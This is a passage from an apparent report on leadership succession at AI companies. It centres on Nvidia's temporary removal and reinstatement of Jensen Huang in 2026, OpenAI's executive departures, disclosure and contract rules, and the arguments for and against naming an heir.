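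Finding a permanent CEO was harder. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Working With Outside Firm to Identify CEO Candidates* (2026) suggested that the search had started before the resignation. But two days after the resignation, the directors were still choosing a firm to run the search and had not formally approached any candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Is Selecting a Firm for Permanent CEO Search* (2026). They may have had informal help at first. Mint's *End of the road for Jensen Huang?* reported that they had hired the recruiters Heidrick & Struggles by 17 November.

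Outsiders meanwhile suggested their own candidates. IBTimes Australia's *Who Will Be Nvidia's Next CEO?* names Ian Buck, who manages Nvidia's AI products for its largest customers, and Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm. President Trump proposed Tim Cook, who had handed Apple over to John Ternus in September. One investor wanted Kress and Buck to share the job.

On the results call, Jones said the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Kress told investors, "We've got this." Quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, but the quarter ended on 25 October, too early to show how Nvidia would do without Huang.

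Huang had said hours before the call that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. Elon Musk and many other technology founders campaigned for him, and the share price was falling. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump phoned Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the directors.

On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to take Huang back. Nvidia said the directors were satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior government officials, saw no national security risk. The board's own investigation was still running. Kress returned to being only the finance chief, and the search for a successor ended without producing a candidate.

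Dan Ye, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks Huang returned partly "because nobody can replace him", according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia faces only more scrutiny after CEO Jensen Huang's bruising week* (2026). That is plausible, though a board with an excellent successor ready would still have faced the president, the founders and angry shareholders, but could at least have offered them that successor.

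Nvidia still had no succession plan on 5 December. It has set up a board committee on national security and is hiring a chief compliance officer. IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026) says directors have also discussed expanding the board or replacing some members. None of this settles who would take over if Huang had to leave again, which could happen because several investigations continue and one senator told him at a hearing on 3 December to resign for good.

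### What a plan settles in advance

| Part of the plan | What the board decides beforehand | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency successor | Who can start within hours, and who steps in if that person can't | Two interim CEOs in three days, as at OpenAI in 2023 |
| Longer list | Several candidates for the permanent job, inside and outside the company | A search that begins after the CEO has gone |
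| Delegated powers | What the stand-in may sign, spend and approve alone | Stalled decisions, or decisions the board didn't want |
| System access | Who controls accounts, payments and model weights | A lockout, or a dismissed founder who can still log in |
| Messages | Who tells staff, partners and governments, in what order | Rumours, and partners who learn the news from the press |
| Retention terms | What key staff receive if they stay | Competitors hiring the research team during the search |
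| The founder's later role | Whether the founder advises, leaves or may come back | Two people competing for the staff's loyalty |

The emergency successor does not have to be a candidate for the permanent job. A finance chief can keep a company steady for three months without being the right person to choose its research strategy. But the board needs to secure this person's support beforehand, which OpenAI's directors failed to do with Mira Murati in 2023.

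A board probably needs to choose two possible stand-ins, because the best one depends on why the CEO has gone. A loyal deputy who shares the founder's plans is ideal if the founder falls ill, but may resign in protest or work for the founder's return if the board has fired the founder.

Delegating powers matters most where the founder has made many of the decisions personally. About 60 people reported directly to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. *Who will lead Nvidia after Jensen Huang?* (The Indian Express, 2026), citing the New York Times, notes that recruiters said a new chief executive would have to change that. A plan could have assigned ten of them to each of six senior executives from the first day. At a frontier developer, the plan should also name a deputy to take over the CEO's safety approvals. Anthropic's policy doesn't name one.

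A simple way for a board to test these arrangements is to have the founder take two weeks off, with no contact, while the stand-in runs the company. Any payment, password or decision that still needs the founder points to a gap in the plan.

The messages should differ for a death, an illness, a resignation and a dismissal. After a death, staff mainly want to know who is in charge, but after a dismissal they also want to know why, and a board that hasn't decided how much it can say will have to improvise an answer. Nvidia's directors announced Huang's exit four days after expressing confidence in him, which made their later promise not to reinstate him harder to believe.

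Retention terms can be expensive and still worth the money. Promising 50 researchers $10 million each to stay for a year after the CEO leaves would cost a developer $500 million. That is less than 4% of what Meta paid in 2025 to buy a stake in Scale AI and hire its founder. Paying half after six months and half after twelve would give the researchers a reason to stay until a permanent CEO had settled in.

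Nvidia most needed the part of a succession plan that covers the founder's later role. Huang had left the board but remained the largest individual shareholder, and nothing stopped him from asking for his job back. A board can decide in advance not to discuss a founder's return until an investigation has finished, which would have given Kress at least a few weeks of undisputed authority.

### Rules, insurance and contracts

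American rules require prompt disclosure of a CEO's departure but very little preparation for it. A listed company must report the departure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K within four business days. Boardroom Alpha, a data service on boards and filings, lists CEO and CFO departures among the events that trigger this form.

The company must say when a CEO left, but not why. But if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, the filing must describe the disagreement. Nvidia (2026) used Item 5.02 in January to report that a director, Persis Drell, had resigned for professional reasons. A founder who is both CEO and director could force a company to reveal more by resigning from the board in protest.

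A company's public statements must not mislead investors. Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC has opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. A board that publicly backs its CEO while still gathering facts takes legal and reputational risks.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish governance guidelines that address succession, including in an emergency. The guidelines only have to set out policies, so a company can comply without revealing any names. Nasdaq, where Nvidia, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta trade, has no equivalent rule. Shareholders can propose that a board adopt a plan, but the votes are usually only advisory, and a founder with most of the votes can defeat the proposal. OpenAI will face none of these requirements until it lists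 its shares.

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must each certify its accounts. When the finance chief becomes interim CEO and keeps the old job, as Kress did, one person has to sign both certificates, and investors no longer have a second senior executive vouching for the numbers.

Key-person insurance does not cover resignation or dismissal, so it would have paid nothing when OpenAI fired Altman, when Hassabis changed jobs or when Huang resigned. Payouts are also small by the industry's standards. $100 million would cover about one day of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceXAI at full capacity.

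A key-person clause in a contract can be a bigger danger than a missing insurance policy, because it gives the other party new rights when a founder leaves. For example, a lender might be able to stop lending if the board does not appoint a replacement acceptable to the lender within 90 days of the CEO's departure. Investment funds use a similar clause, which halts new investments when a named manager leaves.

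Such a clause reassures the lender but weakens the board, because directors may have to risk the company's financing to fire the CEO. A founder who negotiates the contract has little reason to object to the clause. The board can reduce this risk by insisting that the clause name three executives and apply only if two of them leave, or that it allow an interim CEO during the search. The company should also keep a list of every contract with such a clause, because 90 days gives a newcomer little time to find them all.

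### OpenAI's missing deputies

At the start of 2026, OpenAI had several executives who might have run the company if Altman had suddenly left. Fidji Simo ran its products and business operations and had sat on its board before joining the staff. Brad Lightcap had spent eight years as its finance chief and then its chief operating officer. Denise Dresser, who arrived in December 2025, took over much of his commercial work in April.

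All three had left or announced their exits by late August. Simo stepped down in July after a chronic illness she had lived with for seven years worsened severely, and she became a part-time adviser, according to News Anyway (2026). Lightcap said he was leaving to start something new. Dresser left after about eight months, and OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, the former president of the cybersecurity company Wiz.

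In April alone, OpenAI also lost the head of its video generator Sora, a vice president for science and the technology chief for its business applications. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* cites Business Insider's count of thirteen senior departures by 21 August and adds a fourteenth, Chris Malone, who ran data centres. OpenAI had divided Malone's work among three people before he left, so a departure need not leave a gap if the company prepares for it.

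Greg Brockman's responsibilities grew with nearly every exit. According to Parekh, Brockman took charge of products when Simo went on leave, and then of almost the whole commercial operation in a later reorganisation. He now answers only to Altman. Brockman said "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant" when asked about the turnover on CNBC.

Parekh thinks OpenAI made the changes to put one operator in charge before it lists its shares, which it expects to do in 2027 or sooner. Brockman disputes that the departures are unusual and told the Wall Street Journal that departures from OpenAI attract more scrutiny than those from other companies. Either way, OpenAI is now better prepared for some kinds of departure and worse prepared for others.

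If Altman fell ill, Brockman could take over at once, but he would be a poor choice if the board dismissed Altman, because he resigned within hours the last time it did so. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, might be the safest stand-in in that case, for the same reasons that made Kress an obvious choice at Nvidia. If Brockman became ill, as Simo did, Altman would have to take back most of the company's operations or divide them among executives who are new to their jobs.

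Altman has reportedly said that he would eventually hand OpenAI over to an AI model. This is a prediction about what AI will be able to do and can't serve as a succession plan. Delaware law explicitly requires directors, but not officers, to be human. Once OpenAI has listed its shares, however, its CEO will have to certify the accounts personally, which a model can't do, and could face criminal penalties for knowingly certifying false ones. Even if the law changed, the board would need a person to take charge if Altman left before a suitable model existed.

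### What the other developers have disclosed

No frontier developer has publicly named its leader's successor. Boards often keep succession plans confidential, so a company that hasn't named anyone may still have a plan. The table therefore lists the people who seem best placed to step in, based on their current jobs.

| Developer | Who might step in | What outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, or Sarah Friar after a dismissal | Whether the board has agreed on either |
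| Anthropic | Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder | Whether she or another founder is first in line |
| Google DeepMind | Whomever Sundar Pichai chooses | Who could replace Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| SpaceX's AI division | Michael Nicolls already runs it | Who would control Musk's votes |
| Meta's AI work | Alexandr Wang already runs it | Who would replace Zuckerberg as CEO |

Anthropic has disclosed more about succession than most labs, but its best-known provision concerns votes. A confidential successor would inherit Dario Amodei's vote in Founder LLC but would not become chief executive.

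Daniela Amodei would be the natural choice in an emergency. But she sits on the board's nominating committee, so if it helped choose the next CEO, she would have to recuse herself or help judge her own candidacy. And if the board had dismissed her brother, she and the board might both find it impossible for her to replace him.

In that case, Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, is another plausible stand-in. He knows how to lead a large company and does not owe his position to either sibling. But if he stepped in, the board would lose its independent leader when it most needed one.

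Only Google DeepMind has shown that it could plan a handover. Alphabet could prepare another successor as it prepared Kavukcuoglu, although several people it might have chosen left in 2026.

### The case against naming an heir

Huang defended Nvidia's lack of a succession plan to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to Mint's *Who will replace Jensen Huang?* (2026), he said anyone he had picked as heir ten years ago would be "precisely the wrong person today". He also said that Nvidia prefers to develop many leaders and that several of its executives could run the company.

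He is right that a successor chosen in 2016, when Nvidia was best known for video-game graphics, would no longer have suited the company. But a board can review its choice every year, and an emergency successor only has to suit the company for the next few months. If several executives could run Nvidia, the directors could have listed them. Instead, they began looking outside the company at once and reportedly contacted Haas. Responsible boards often compare outsiders with internal candidates, so this doesn't show that Nvidia's executives were unsuitable, but it does suggest the directors were less sure of them than Huang was.

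Naming a successor can also drive away the other candidates. When General Electric chose Jeffrey Immelt to succeed Jack Welch in 2000, the two executives it passed over soon left to run Home Depot and 3M. The risk is greater at an AI developer, where a disappointed research chief could raise billions for a new company and take colleagues with them. The chosen successor may also leave if the wait is too long.

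Secrecy reduces this problem. The board can keep its list private, tell only the emergency successor, and choose someone for that role who doesn't want the permanent job. But investors and staff then can't judge the plan, and it may leak. For a frontier developer, the best compromise seems to be publishing the process and keeping the names private. Outsiders would know that the board reviews its list every year and who may approve a model release during a vacancy, and rivals for the top job would have no announcement to react to.

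Founders also have a self-interested reason to avoid a plan. Dan Ye told The Korea Times that having no successor protects Jensen Huang's position at Nvidia: "If I were Jensen, I would not create a successor right now." Jeff Rosenthal, a specialist in succession planning, considers planning the board's responsibility. He says that if Nvidia's directors can't persuade Huang to work on a plan soon, they are unable to push back on him at all. Rosenthal also says that companies with strong plans have better long-term share performance. Even if they do, the plans may not be the cause, since a board careful enough to write one is probably careful about other things.

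The hardest objection to answer is that a plan can transfer a founder's powers but not the founder's relationships. Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, told Cybernews that Nvidia's product plans were largely visible for several years ahead, but he worried about losing Huang as the "chief conductor" of a complicated system of suppliers, customers and investments. Nvidia had agreed in August to provide up to $105 billion in financing for a data centre campus that OpenAI would lease, so Nvidia's partners had good reason to care who ran it.

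Some relationships do pass to other people, especially when those people have had time to build their own. Within a week of Huang's exit, Kress could tell investors that leaders from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, were in the office and helping. A succession plan could have given her and Buck years of meetings with the heads of Nvidia's suppliers and largest customers before they needed those relationships, though Trump would probably still have phoned Huang.
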